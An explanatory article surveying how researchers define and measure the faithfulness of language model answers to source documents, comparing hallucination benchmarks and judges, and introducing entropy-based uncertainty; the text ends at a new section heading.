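# Faithfulness of language model answers to their sources, and uncertainty as a measure of it

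## What does it mean for an answer to be faithful to its source?

In research on language models, an answer is faithful if the text it should be based on supports every claim in it. Faithfulness matters whenever people ask a model to work from a document, for example to summarise a news article or answer a customer's question from a manual. Models do this fluently but occasionally write things the document does not contain. Because a model computes a probability for every word it produces, many researchers have tried to use those probabilities to find doubtful statements without checking each answer against its document line by line. Whether this works depends partly on what "doubtful" means, and researchers have never agreed on one set of terms.

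A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it computes a next-token probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.85 to "Canberra", 0.1 to "Sydney", and the remaining 0.05 to all other tokens combined. The software then takes the most likely token, or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities at each step (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, 2026), so three tokens at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 make a sequence with probability 0.36.

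In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a search system fetches passages that look relevant to a question and places them in the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, write x for the question, r for the passages and y for the answer. Every token then depends on both x and r:

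p(y | x, r) = p(y₁ | x, r) · p(y₂ | x, r, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, r, y₁, y₂) · …

The source here is the passages; in summarisation it is the document. A claim is one statement in the answer that a reader can check separately. "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 1998" contains two claims, who founded Google and when, and either could be wrong while the other is right. Fadeeva and colleagues also record which tokens express each claim, so that they can turn token probabilities into a score for the claim. The model's memory is the information stored in its weights during training. A model with a source in its prompt can use both the source and its memory, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which one it used.

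### Faithful and factual

A claim is faithful if the source supports it and factual if it is true, and it can be either one without the other. Fadeeva and colleagues count a claim as supported if the source passages entail it, meaning that anyone who accepts the passages must also accept the claim.

*The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but unfaithful to its source. The source gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, but the model answers 1998, which is correct. Suppose the source reads "Larry Page and Sergey Brin founded Google in 2001". An answer could then be faithful or unfaithful to the source, and in either case it could be true or false.

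| Claim in the answer | Faithful to the source? | Factual? |
|---|---|---|
| Page and Brin founded Google | Yes | Yes |
| Google's founding year was 2001 | Yes | No |
| Google's founding year was 1998 | No | Yes |
| Google's founding year was 1995 | No | No |

The two middle rows cause nearly all the difficulty. The third row is better for someone who wants to know when Google began, but the second is better for someone who asked what the document contains. A lawyer summarising a witness statement, for example, needs the date the witness gave, even if it is wrong.

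A claim is unsupported if it contradicts the source, as "1998" does, or if it adds information that is not in the source, as "Google has its headquarters in California" does.

### Contradicting the source, and adding to it

This division comes from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020). The study collected one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles from four systems and from the BBC's own journalists. Three annotators marked all text that the article did not support, but not paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents material from the article. For example, one system called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", when the article mentions him as a likely rival candidate. An extrinsic hallucination adds material from outside the article. Another system dated the mayoral election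 to 2016, which is correct but which the article never states.

Between 73 and 79 percent of the systems' summaries contained at least one stretch that all three annotators marked. Those systems are long obsolete, but a more lasting result is that 77 percent of the journalists' own sentences failed too. The dataset treats the opening line of each article as its summary, and opening lines often include facts that the body does not repeat. The researchers presumed those facts were true, whereas more than 90 percent of the systems' extrinsic additions were false, a difference that a test of support alone does not detect.

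Later writers defined the first category more narrowly. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) describes what became the standard reading, in which intrinsic errors contradict the source and extrinsic errors are statements that cannot be verified from it. The Khan example fits this reading badly, because the article neither contradicts nor supports the claim that he was once mayor.

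Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a test that needs no such sorting. A claim passes if an ordinary reader would affirm it with "According to the source" placed in front. The test does not judge whether the claim is true, so if the source wrongly gives Google's founding year as 2001, then 2001 passes and 1998 fails. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to some other measure. The test applies to the full meaning of a sentence in its context, so annotators have to read "he was 25 years old" as "George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out". They first judge whether they can understand the answer without the source, then see the source and judge whether it supports the answer. An answer with any unsupported part fails. *Averaging Bias* (2026) gives similarly strict instructions to a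 sentence-level judge. A sentence is faithful only if the source directly supports or trivially entails every factual claim in it, and doubtful cases count as unfaithful.

The word "extrinsic" has since gained a second meaning. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, use it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data, and use "intrinsic" for output that is inconsistent with the prompt, including anything the output adds to it. The claim about California is therefore an extrinsic error for Maynez and colleagues, because the one-sentence source about Google does not mention it, but an intrinsic error under the newer scheme, because the prompt does not support it. Hajji and colleagues follow the newer scheme in their experiments on attention and credit it to a 2023 survey by Ziwei Ji and others. That seems to be a mistake, because Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026),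 who trace the history in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, report that the survey used the source-based definition, as do Liu and colleagues. Readers need to know which meaning a paper uses before they can interpret a report that some method catches extrinsic errors.

### What counts as a hallucination

The term "hallucination" is even more ambiguous. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *FaithBench* that it can mean either "nonfactual" or "unfaithful", and they use it to mean "unfaithful". If the source passage says that water has a smell, the answer "water is odorless" is a hallucination in their sense, even though it is true.

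Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) take the same position in *RAGTruth*, a dataset of nearly 18,000 model responses. Annotators marked every unsupported span, including spans that may well be true, such as a remark that a restaurant accepts credit cards when the source does not mention payment. The team included these spans because models often get such details wrong, partly because their memory is out of date, and because people who build RAG systems usually instruct the model not to state facts without support. The possibly true spans carry an extra label so that others can exclude them.

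Fadeeva and colleagues disagree. They do not consider a true statement a hallucination, even if it comes from outside the passages, and they think a fact-checker should prioritize finding false statements. Their detector, FRANQ, therefore estimates whether a statement is true and uses faithfulness only as an intermediate step.

Hajji and colleagues call the faithful/factual split "inadequate and misleading" because, they say, it counts any factually correct output as faithful, even one that contradicts the prompt. That would be a fair complaint if people used the terms that way, but Fadeeva and colleagues state that a claim may be true without support from the passages. The 1998 example, which Hajji and colleagues offer as evidence against the split, is also easy to describe with it. Bang and colleagues raise a better objection, about the model's memory. Suppose a model whose training data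 ends in September 2023 is asked at the end of 2024 for the latest Summer Olympics, and it answers Tokyo. The answer is false, but it agrees with everything the model had to go on, so they don't call it a hallucination. They care about where an error comes from, and labels for support and truth don't record that.

Liu and colleagues treat all of these as choices of a reference. Suppose a prompt says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A researcher on summarisation might call this a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues ask everyone to state what counts as the truth for the task and to add a "conflict policy", a rule for which authority wins when the prompt and the world disagree. This seems to me to describe the disagreement correctly, because Niu and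 Fadeeva would put the credit-card remark in the same row of the table above and differ only over whether that row is a failure.

In the newest proposal, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) suggest using "hallucination" only for wrong answers that express no doubt. They divide these answers by whether rephrasing the question recovers the right answer. They found that only 35 percent of recent papers with "hallucination" in the title define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought hallucination and uncertainty should be kept separate, and 4 had done so in their own work.

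### Hard cases

Even with fixed definitions, people disagree about whether particular sentences are faithful, most often because of inference. If a source gives runtimes of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films, a reader can infer that the trilogy runs 558 minutes, but only if they know that those three films make up the trilogy. Rashkin and colleagues list this among their difficult examples. Niu and colleagues are wary of inference and have a category, "subtle introduction of baseless information", for details and sentiments that a model has inferred beyond the text. They also count it as an error when a model treats a blank field in a restaurant's record as a "no".

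Sentences that rely on background knowledge are even harder to judge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, discuss an article in which the golfer Jack Nicklaus collects his sixth green jacket. A summary reports that he won the Masters Tournament six times. Only readers who know that Masters winners receive a green jacket will see this as a paraphrase rather than a new fact. Ding and colleagues classify a sentence as "Out-Dependent" if the document entails it only when combined with outside knowledge. Of the 2,044 summary sentences they annotated, about 9 percent fell into this class on average across models. Hallucinations made up about 6 percent even for leading models of the time such as GPT-5. The Out-Dependent class is therefore large enough that a model's measured error rate depends on whether evaluators count these sentences as errors. Smaller versions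 of the problem are common. The annotation guide in *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) includes claims that rely on knowing that Christmas falls in December, and claims that change a source's "1001" to "1000".

Trained annotators also disagree. Bao and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. After the annotators had discussed their differences, alpha was 0.75 for clear cases and 0.58 when a "questionable" category was included. The researchers chose summaries on which automatic detectors disagreed, so ordinary text should be easier to label. Still, a detector cannot be expected to agree with annotators more than they agree with each other.

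Most definitions of faithfulness don't account for omissions. Suppose a source reports that a small trial found a drug effective and a larger one found no effect, and the answer mentions only the small trial. The answer is misleading, but the source supports every claim in it. Maynez and colleagues noted a general form of this weakness, which is that a summary that copies the first sentence of a document will always pass an entailment test. Rashkin and colleagues instruct annotators to fail an answer that misleads by leaving out important context, but a procedure that checks claims one at a time can't assign that failure to any single claim.

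The definition still works when a source is wrong, as the second row of the Google table shows, although the error is a problem for the user. The definition fails when a source contradicts itself, because in classical logic a contradiction entails everything. Ding and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both removed such documents from their data, while the FaithEval benchmark includes them deliberately. As *aiXamine* (2025) describes the benchmark, a faithful model should report the conflict instead of picking one answer, and should reply that the answer is unknown when the passages don't contain it.

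Researchers also use "faithful" in two senses that don't concern support from a source. In *RFEval* (2026) and *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a model's written reasoning or explanation is faithful when it reflects what actually produced the answer. Other researchers use the word for phrases such as "I am fairly sure" when they match the model's internal confidence.

### How to grade a warning signal

An uncertainty method gives each claim or answer a number, and a good method gives higher numbers to the bad ones. The usual measure of how well a method does this is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Agnimo and colleagues define it as the probability that an error receives higher uncertainty than a non-error, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose a method ranks ten claims from most to least uncertain, and the only two unsupported claims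 land first and fourth. That gives 2 × 8 = 16 pairs of an unsupported and a supported claim. The first-place claim outranks all eight supported claims and the fourth-place claim outranks six, so AUROC is 14/16, or 0.875.

The area under the precision-recall curve measures how well a method keeps good claims out of the top of the list. Precision is the share of flagged claims that are bad, and recall is the share of all bad claims flagged so far. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each place where a bad claim appears. In the same list, precision is 1/1 at first place and 2/4 at fourth, which averages to 0.75. A method that gives every claim the same score gets the base rate, here 0.2, so the area means little unless we know how common errors are.

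AUROC and the area under the precision-recall curve can differ widely when errors are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, and a method for flagging them ranks 50 supported claims above all ten and the other 940 below. Its AUROC is 940/990, or about 0.95, but its precision-recall area is about 0.10. Someone working down the list would read 50 supported claims before reaching the first unsupported one.

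Neither grade can be computed until someone has decided which claims count as bad. According to Liang and colleagues, most work on uncertainty grades against correctness, which is a separate target from faithfulness to the context. In the earlier example of ten claims, if the claim in first place is unsupported but true, like the 1998 date, the method scores 0.875 when graded for faithfulness. When graded for truth, the same ranking scores 0.67, because the only bad claim is the one in fourth place, and it outranks six of the nine good claims.

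## How is faithfulness checked directly, and how often do models fail?

The obvious way to find unsupported claims is to compare the answer with its source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, by Tamber, Bao and colleagues, gives an example that shows the work involved. A news article reports that an explosion at a chemical plant in Zhangzhou, China, hurt six people. It describes the plant's product, paraxylene, as "reportedly carcinogenic" and mentions that the plant was "slated for" the city of Xiamen until a public backlash in 2007. The model Grok 3 summarized this article.

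A checker first splits the summary into claims, such as "the explosion injured six people", "paraxylene is carcinogenic" and "the plant moved from Xiamen to its present site". It then compares each claim with the relevant part of the article and decides whether the article supports it. The first claim is supported, but the second is not, because Grok dropped the word "reportedly". The third is harder to judge. According to the article, the plant was only slated for Xiamen, which means it never stood there, but the local government also relocated it. The automatic judge in this example counted the third claim as unsupported.

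Errors can occur at every step. A splitter might shorten "reportedly carcinogenic" to "carcinogenic" and so introduce a mistake that wasn't in the summary. Pairing gets difficult when the source is long or when the checker has to find it. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) criticise an older system called SAFE for reading only the snippets that a search engine returns. SAFE may therefore mark a claim as unsupported when the supporting sentence is in a table or footnote further down the page.

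Many checkers give one verdict on the whole answer instead of splitting it into claims, so their failure rates count answers rather than claims. If 2 percent of a model's claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, about 10 percent of its five-claim answers will contain an error (1 − 0.98⁵), as will about 33 percent of its twenty-claim answers (1 − 0.98²⁰).

### Trained checkers

An entailment model is a classifier that predicts whether one text supports another. HHEM, a checker from the company Vectara, works similarly. It compares a summary with its article and returns a score between 0 and 1, and Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination. The score applies to the whole summary, so it doesn't show which statement is wrong.

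Checkers like this have trouble with subtle errors. Bao and colleagues tested a dozen detectors on FaithBench and graded them by balanced accuracy. This is the average of two numbers, the share of bad summaries a detector catches and the share of good summaries it lets through, so guessing scores 50 percent. HHEM-2.1 scored 56 percent, and the best detector, GPT-4 Turbo with a simple prompt, scored 58 percent. In a similar test by Tamber and colleagues, MiniCheck scored 56 percent, the small open version of HHEM scored 53 percent, and AlignScore, which Fadeeva and colleagues use inside FRANQ, scored 50 percent.

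These scores understate how well the checkers do on ordinary text, because Bao and colleagues chose cases on which five popular detectors, including the open version of HHEM, disagreed. MiniCheck was not one of the five, but it did no better. Bao and colleagues put the accuracy of popular detectors below 80 percent on two older test sets, RAGTruth and AggreFact. Several of the FaithBench researchers work at Vectara, which makes HHEM, so they had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

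### Language models as judges

The alternative is to give a general language model the source and the answer and ask whether the answer is faithful to the source. o3-mini-high, a reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), reached a balanced accuracy of 69 percent on FaithBench with one prompt and 63 percent with another, so the wording of the prompt matters a good deal.

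FaithJudge, the method Tamber and colleagues propose, adds examples to the judge's prompt. These are several other models' summaries of the same article as the summary being judged, and people have already marked the errors in them. With these examples, o3-mini-high rose to 84 percent. A vote among three models without long reasoning reached 81 percent. With more examples, the judge caught more of the clear hallucinations and raised only slightly more false alarms.

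The judge writes an explanation along with its verdict, as it did for the paraxylene summary. It can be pedantic. For example, it flagged Grok's statement that an earlier explosion caused no casualties, because the article said there were no reports of casualties. Overall, though, Tamber and colleagues found that it flags slightly too little. Its accuracy also falls to 78 percent when the test includes borderline and harmless additions as errors.

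A more basic limitation of FaithJudge is that it needs human labels for the document it is judging. A benchmark can supply these, but a company whose customers upload new documents every day cannot. Some of the improvement may also come from imitating the annotators, since the examples show how strict they were with that article.

### The main test sets

RAGTruth, the dataset from Niu and colleagues, covers summarisation, question answering, and writing prose from structured records such as a restaurant's listing. FaithJudge's balanced accuracy is about 85 percent on each of the three tasks, compared with between 75 and 82 percent for the same judge without examples. RAGTruth is easier than FaithBench because nobody selected its responses for being hard to judge.

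For FaithBench, Bao and colleagues took passages from Vectara's original leaderboard and ten models' summaries of each. They kept passages for which hallucination detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing garbled texts left 66 passages and 660 summaries. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled suspect spans as "unwanted" (clear errors), "benign" (unsupported but true or sensible) or "questionable" (open to dispute). In the first round, when they worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

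A model's failure rate and rank depend on which of the three labels count as failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an unwanted span in 49 percent of its summaries, which put it fourth of the ten models. If benign and questionable spans also count, its rate rises to 84 percent and it drops to joint seventh.

FACTS Grounding uses longer documents. Google DeepMind (2024) released it with 1,719 examples, each of which combines a document, a request, and an instruction to answer only from the document. According to *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), contractors wrote requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens from fields such as finance, medicine and law, and avoided requests that call for mathematics or expert knowledge. A response fails if any claim that needs support lacks it. It also fails if it avoids the question, because otherwise a model could score well with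 a vague reply, such as that a company's revenue fell because of "challenges".

The second version, from December 2025, uses the same prompts but different judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both evaluate every response, and the score is the average of the two. Cheng and colleagues compared each judge with human ratings of 320 responses and reported a macro-F1 of about 65 for both. F1 combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported responses. A judge that approved every response would score about 44.

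The published precision and recall figures also let us calculate how many errors each judge made. People had rated 68 of the 320 responses as unsupported. Gemini caught 33 of these and wrongly flagged 42 supported ones, while GPT-5 caught 46 and wrongly flagged 69. On average, the two judges would have reported a failure rate of about 30 percent, compared with 21 percent from the human ratings. The benchmark may still rank models in roughly the right order, but its absolute failure rates are probably too high.

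The judges of the first version were too lenient. With the original prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro caught only 10 of the 68 unsupported responses, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 19, and GPT-4o caught 20. The best score on the first leaderboard was 83.6 percent. A year later, the best score on the same prompts was 74.2 percent, but stricter judging could explain the drop even if the models had not become worse.

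Vectara replaced its test in late 2025 because the leading models were all scoring close together near the top. The old set had 1,000 articles, and the best models had hallucination rates of 0.6 to 0.8 percent in August 2025, according to Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*. The new set has more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens, and about half are difficult texts such as the reference manual for an electronic component. Vectara prompts models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length. HHEM then scores each summary. Refusals don't count as hallucinations, but Vectara reports how often each model answers so that readers can spot one that avoids the hard articles.

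### Answers that cite their own sources

All of these tests give the model a document. HalluHard instead asks 950 opening questions about law, medicine, research papers and programming, and a second model plays the user and asks two follow-ups to each. For all but the programming questions, the model must cite a source for each factual claim, so the source is whatever it chooses to cite. A claim can fail because the cited work doesn't exist or is cited with the wrong details, or because the work is real but doesn't support the claim. In one example, a model correctly cited a paper on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, but described the questions as time-sensitive, when the paper says that their answers should not change.

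The judge in HalluHard searches the web up to five times per claim, opens full pages and PDFs, selects the most relevant 1,500 words or so, and then decides whether the source supports the claim. Fan and colleagues compared it with two postgraduate students on more than 120 claims. The students agreed with each other on 92.5 percent of these decisions. The judge agreed with their consensus on 87.9 percent, compared with 81.8 percent for SAFE.

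Without web access, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 60 percent of this test and GPT-5.2 with reasoning on 54 percent. Web search cut these rates to 30 and 38 percent, mainly by fixing the citations. On the research questions, GPT-5.2's rate of bad references fell from 28 to 6 percent, but 52 percent of its claims still lacked support in the work it cited. Claude's rate of unsupported claims was 30 percent, though this may partly reflect its choice of easier sources. It cited more encyclopedias, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, whose PDFs models often cannot open. On the legal questions, search did not help GPT-5.2.

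Between 3 and 20 percent of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared in later answers in the same conversation, apparently because the model treats its own earlier text as reliable.

Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites an October 2025 study of news assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters. The study found significant issues in 45 percent of responses and sourcing problems in 31 percent. The sourcing figure is closer to a measure of faithfulness, but a response can have a sourcing problem without containing an unsupported claim.

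### Why the failure rates differ so much

The table shows the published results. Companies have since released newer versions of most of these models, so the figures are more useful for comparing the tests than for estimating how often current models fail as of late 2026.

| Test and date of results | One failure is | Who decides | Failure rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithBench, October 2024 | a summary with an unwanted span | people | 39% (GPT-4o) to 74% (Command-R) |
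| FaithJudge leaderboard, 2025 | a response | o3-mini-high with labelled examples | 6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 21% (Qwen2.5-72B), selected models |
| Vectara's new set, late 2025 | a summary | HHEM | 3.3% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) to 13.6% (Gemini 3 Pro), among models Vectara named |
| FACTS Grounding v2, December 2025 | an unsupported or evasive response | GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 71% (o4-mini) |
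| HalluHard with web search, February 2026 | a claim, or a whole response in coding | GPT-5-mini | 30% (Claude Opus 4.5) to 38% (GPT-5.2) |

Hallucination rates vary partly because benchmarks choose different cases, which explains FaithBench's high rates. Vectara also found more hallucinations when the articles were longer and more complex.

The choice of checker can matter even more. On Vectara's old leaderboard, which used HHEM as the checker, o3-mini-high had a rate below 1 percent, but on the FaithJudge leaderboard its rate is 12.5 percent. The two leaderboards use different texts, so the comparison isn't exact, but some of the rates on the old one were probably low because HHEM failed to detect errors. Judge models may also give higher scores to models from their own family. Cheng and colleagues use two judges because models tend to rate their own output generously, yet the four best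 grounding scores on their leaderboard still belong to Gemini and GPT models, the same families as the judges. These are also strong models, so bias may not be the reason.

HalluHard differs most because it tests whether a model can find good evidence as well as answer faithfully from it. Its failure rates are also mostly per claim. A model that fails on 30 percent of its claims would get almost no long answer entirely right, so a 30 percent rate on HalluHard is much worse than the same rate on FACTS Grounding, which scores whole answers.

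None of these rates measures how much a model knows. The FACTS leaderboard tests that separately, with factual questions that models answer from memory. Gemini 3 Pro scored higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on that test, 76 percent to 63, but lower on grounding, 69 percent to 74. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62 percent on grounding and 31 percent from memory.

### Do reasoning models do worse?

When Vectara introduced its new set, it noted that some well-known reasoning models had done badly. Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest rate.

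The result is real, but it doesn't show that reasoning causes hallucination, because the models also differ in size and training. Other tests of faithfulness to a supplied text show no consistent pattern. On the FaithJudge leaderboard, Gemini 2.5 Pro (6.7 percent) and a later version of DeepSeek-R1 (9.8 percent) had much lower hallucination rates than GPT-4o (15.9 percent), which doesn't reason at length. On FACTS Grounding, the reasoning model Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest, but OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored lower (36 percent) than the company's non-reasoning GPT-4.1 (46 percent).

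Fan and colleagues ran a better experiment on HalluHard, changing only the amount of reasoning. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46 percent of claims with reasoning off and 26 to 34 percent with it on, depending on the setting. More reasoning effort did not reliably help, and Claude Opus 4.5 did about equally well at every effort level. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning modes performed nearly identically across the benchmark. These results are evidence that reasoning is not harmful in general, but a model does well on HalluHard by recalling or finding the right source, whereas on Vectara's test it loses marks for going beyond a source it already has.

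Longer summaries may explain Vectara's result. If reasoning models put more claims in their summaries, more of the summaries will contain an error even if each claim is as reliable as before. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 920 different references at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 647 with reasoning off. Vectara limits summaries to a fifth of the original's length, but that still allows about 6,400 tokens for the longest articles. Reasoning models may also draw more conclusions from what they read, which Vectara's prompt forbids. Running the same model on Vectara's articles with reasoning on and off, and with summaries of equal length, would help distinguish these explanations.

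### What direct checking requires

A direct check takes time and requires both the source and a judge, separate from the original model run, to compare the answer with it. The two students who labelled HalluHard claims spent about ten hours on ten responses, because they had to understand the research papers first. An automatic judge is much quicker, but it still has to process the source again, and search for it if it isn't at hand. Vectara argues that language model judges are too slow and expensive for many live applications, and that a judge may miss the same kinds of error as the model it is judging. Vectara sells a competing product, but its point about speed and cost is hard to dispute for an application that must answer within a second or two.

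Small classifiers like HHEM are faster, but they miss many subtle errors. The most accurate method, FaithJudge, depends on human labels that new documents don't have. These drawbacks are the main reason researchers look for a warning signal inside the model that wrote the answer.

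## Why would a model's uncertainty indicate an unsupported claim?

Entropy turns a model's next-token probabilities into one number for how spread out they are:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is in bits. In the earlier example, "Canberra" had a probability of 0.85, "Sydney" 0.1 and all other tokens 0.05. If we count the other tokens as one outcome, the entropy is 0.20 + 0.33 + 0.22 = 0.75 bits. It would be 0 if "Canberra" had all the probability, and 1.58 bits if the three outcomes were equally likely. Entropy describes the whole set of options, so it is 0.75 bits even if the software draws "Sydney".

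A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, just as a calibrated weather forecaster sees rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast. Suppose two models give the same 300 answers with different probabilities:

| Answers | Correct | Calibrated model's probability | Overconfident model's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
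| 100 | 90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

Both models rank the answers in the same order, so both have an AUROC of 0.71. Overconfidence alone doesn't make a ranking worse, but it misleads anyone who takes 0.90 to mean a 90% chance. A calibrated model can still rank answers poorly. As Kalai and Vempala note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), a forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day is calibrated. Those forecasts are the same every day, though, so they don't distinguish wet days from dry ones.

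### Missing knowledge and real ambiguity

Researchers usually divide uncertainty by its cause. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information reduces it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity in the matter itself. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training data would justify a forecast other than 50 percent.

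A method for finding unsupported claims should respond to missing knowledge. A model whose source gives no founding year for Google lacks knowledge, while a model choosing between "began" and "started" does not, yet both situations raise the entropy. Xiao and Wang (2021), in *On Hallucination and Predictive Uncertainty in Conditional Language Generation*, separated the two by training several copies of a model and comparing their predictions:

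epistemic uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Suppose three copies of a model each give a probability of 1/3 to each of three tokens. The averaged prediction and the separate ones all have an entropy of 1.58 bits, so none of the uncertainty is epistemic. Now suppose each copy gives 0.98 to a different token and 0.01 to each of the other two. The averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1.58 bits, but each separate prediction has only 0.16. The remaining 1.42 bits are epistemic uncertainty, because the copies strongly favor different tokens.

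Few people can afford to train several copies of a large language model, and researchers also disagree about which cases count as aleatoric uncertainty and which as epistemic. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2025) treats an ambiguous question as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. *Prompting the Unknown* (Zhang, Verma and colleagues, 2024) treats a prompt that leaves out necessary details as a source of epistemic uncertainty, because a fuller prompt would remove it. *Position* (2025), a critique of these definitions, considers a case in which only two candidate models remain and each is certain of a different answer. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its highest if it is defined as disagreement between the candidates, but close to zero if it is defined by how many remain. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) calls the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty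 "too crude" for language models. The division is still a useful reminder that high entropy can have a harmless cause.

### The argument in four premises

The case for using uncertainty to find unsupported claims goes like this:

1. Where the source fixes the answer, the model's probability gathers on one continuation. This can fail if the answer has many possible wordings, or if the model's memory favours a different answer.
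2. Where the source does not fix the answer, the model has to guess. This can fail if the model writes that the source doesn't say, or if it remembers the answer from training. A remembered answer is unsupported, but it isn't a guess.
3. Guessing spreads probability over several continuations. This can fail if training has led the model to favour one guess strongly, as with a common misconception.
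4. Someone can read that spread and tell it apart from other kinds. This can fail if the measure mixes doubt about facts with choices of wording, or if the company running the model doesn't release its probabilities.

### The first evidence: captions and tables

Xiao and Wang tested the link between spread and unsupported claims on small systems built for a single task. In image captioning, where the source is a photograph, they grouped the objects named in captions by the entropy at the word for each object. The share of objects missing from the photograph rose with entropy in all four systems. They also labelled the verbs in 400 captions per system by hand. In the lowest entropy group, 0 to 3 percent of the verbs did not fit the picture, compared with 22 to 44 percent in the highest. One system wrote "motorcycle" with an entropy of 0.58 for an ordinary photograph and 4.80 for a photograph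 of a motorcycle covered in vines.

Epistemic uncertainty was the better guide, with correlations with hallucination of 0.27 to 0.36, against 0.13 to 0.30 for aleatoric uncertainty. Both are weak.

The second task was to write a sentence from a Wikipedia table. Xiao and Wang took the 5 percent of sentences with the highest average entropy, the 5 percent with the lowest, and 5 percent from the middle. Annotators judged whether the sentences were faithful to the table, rather than whether they were true. They rated 41 percent of the high-entropy sentences faithful, 79 percent of the middle group and 99 percent of the low-entropy group. However, only 46 percent of the high-entropy sentences were fluent, so high entropy may have been a sign of bad writing in general. If so, it would be less useful for finding unfaithful sentences from a modern model, which writes fluently.

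Xiao and Wang also used uncertainty to change what the systems wrote. Beam search builds a sentence while keeping several of the most probable partial versions at each step. Their version subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, u, from the score of each candidate:

score = log p(y | x) − λ · u(y | x)

With the heaviest epistemic penalty, the share of hallucinated objects in one system's captions fell from 5.5 to 3.6 percent, and the captions named 11 percent fewer objects. With the heaviest aleatoric penalty, the share fell only to 4.1 percent, and 28 percent of the captions became generic, such as "there is no image here to provide a caption for". On the tables, a light epistemic penalty raised the share of faithful sentences from 79 to 84 percent but cut fluency from 92 to 83 percent. A heavier one lowered the faithful share to 80 percent. Annotators read only 100 sentences per setting, so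 the five-point gain could be chance. The method also removed true statements that the model was unsure about.

### Fuller prompts and narrower answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether information in the prompt makes a model's answers vary less. They took 100 multiple-choice medical questions and deleted a growing share of the background text, by sentence, by fact or by token. They sampled 100 answers to each version and computed the entropy over the answer letters, so differences in wording had no effect. As the text shrank, accuracy fell and entropy rose for all the models, though less smoothly for the smaller ones. Gemma 2 27B with the full text did better than GPT-4o-mini with 80 percent of the text or less.

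They also proved that entropy falls as a prompt becomes more informative. In their framework, the spread of responses comes from details missing from the prompt, the quality of the language model, randomness in the task, and different ways of wording one answer. If the prompt is complete and the model has perfectly learned how prompts map to responses, only randomness and wording remain. Real models don't learn this mapping perfectly, and in a further experiment, irrelevant additions to the prompt increased the spread.

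This is good evidence that a model's probability becomes more concentrated when the prompt contains what the model needs. It is weaker evidence about unsupported claims, because Zhang and colleagues graded the answers for correctness. They also warn that a model can be wrong even when its entropy is low.

### Why a calibrated model guesses

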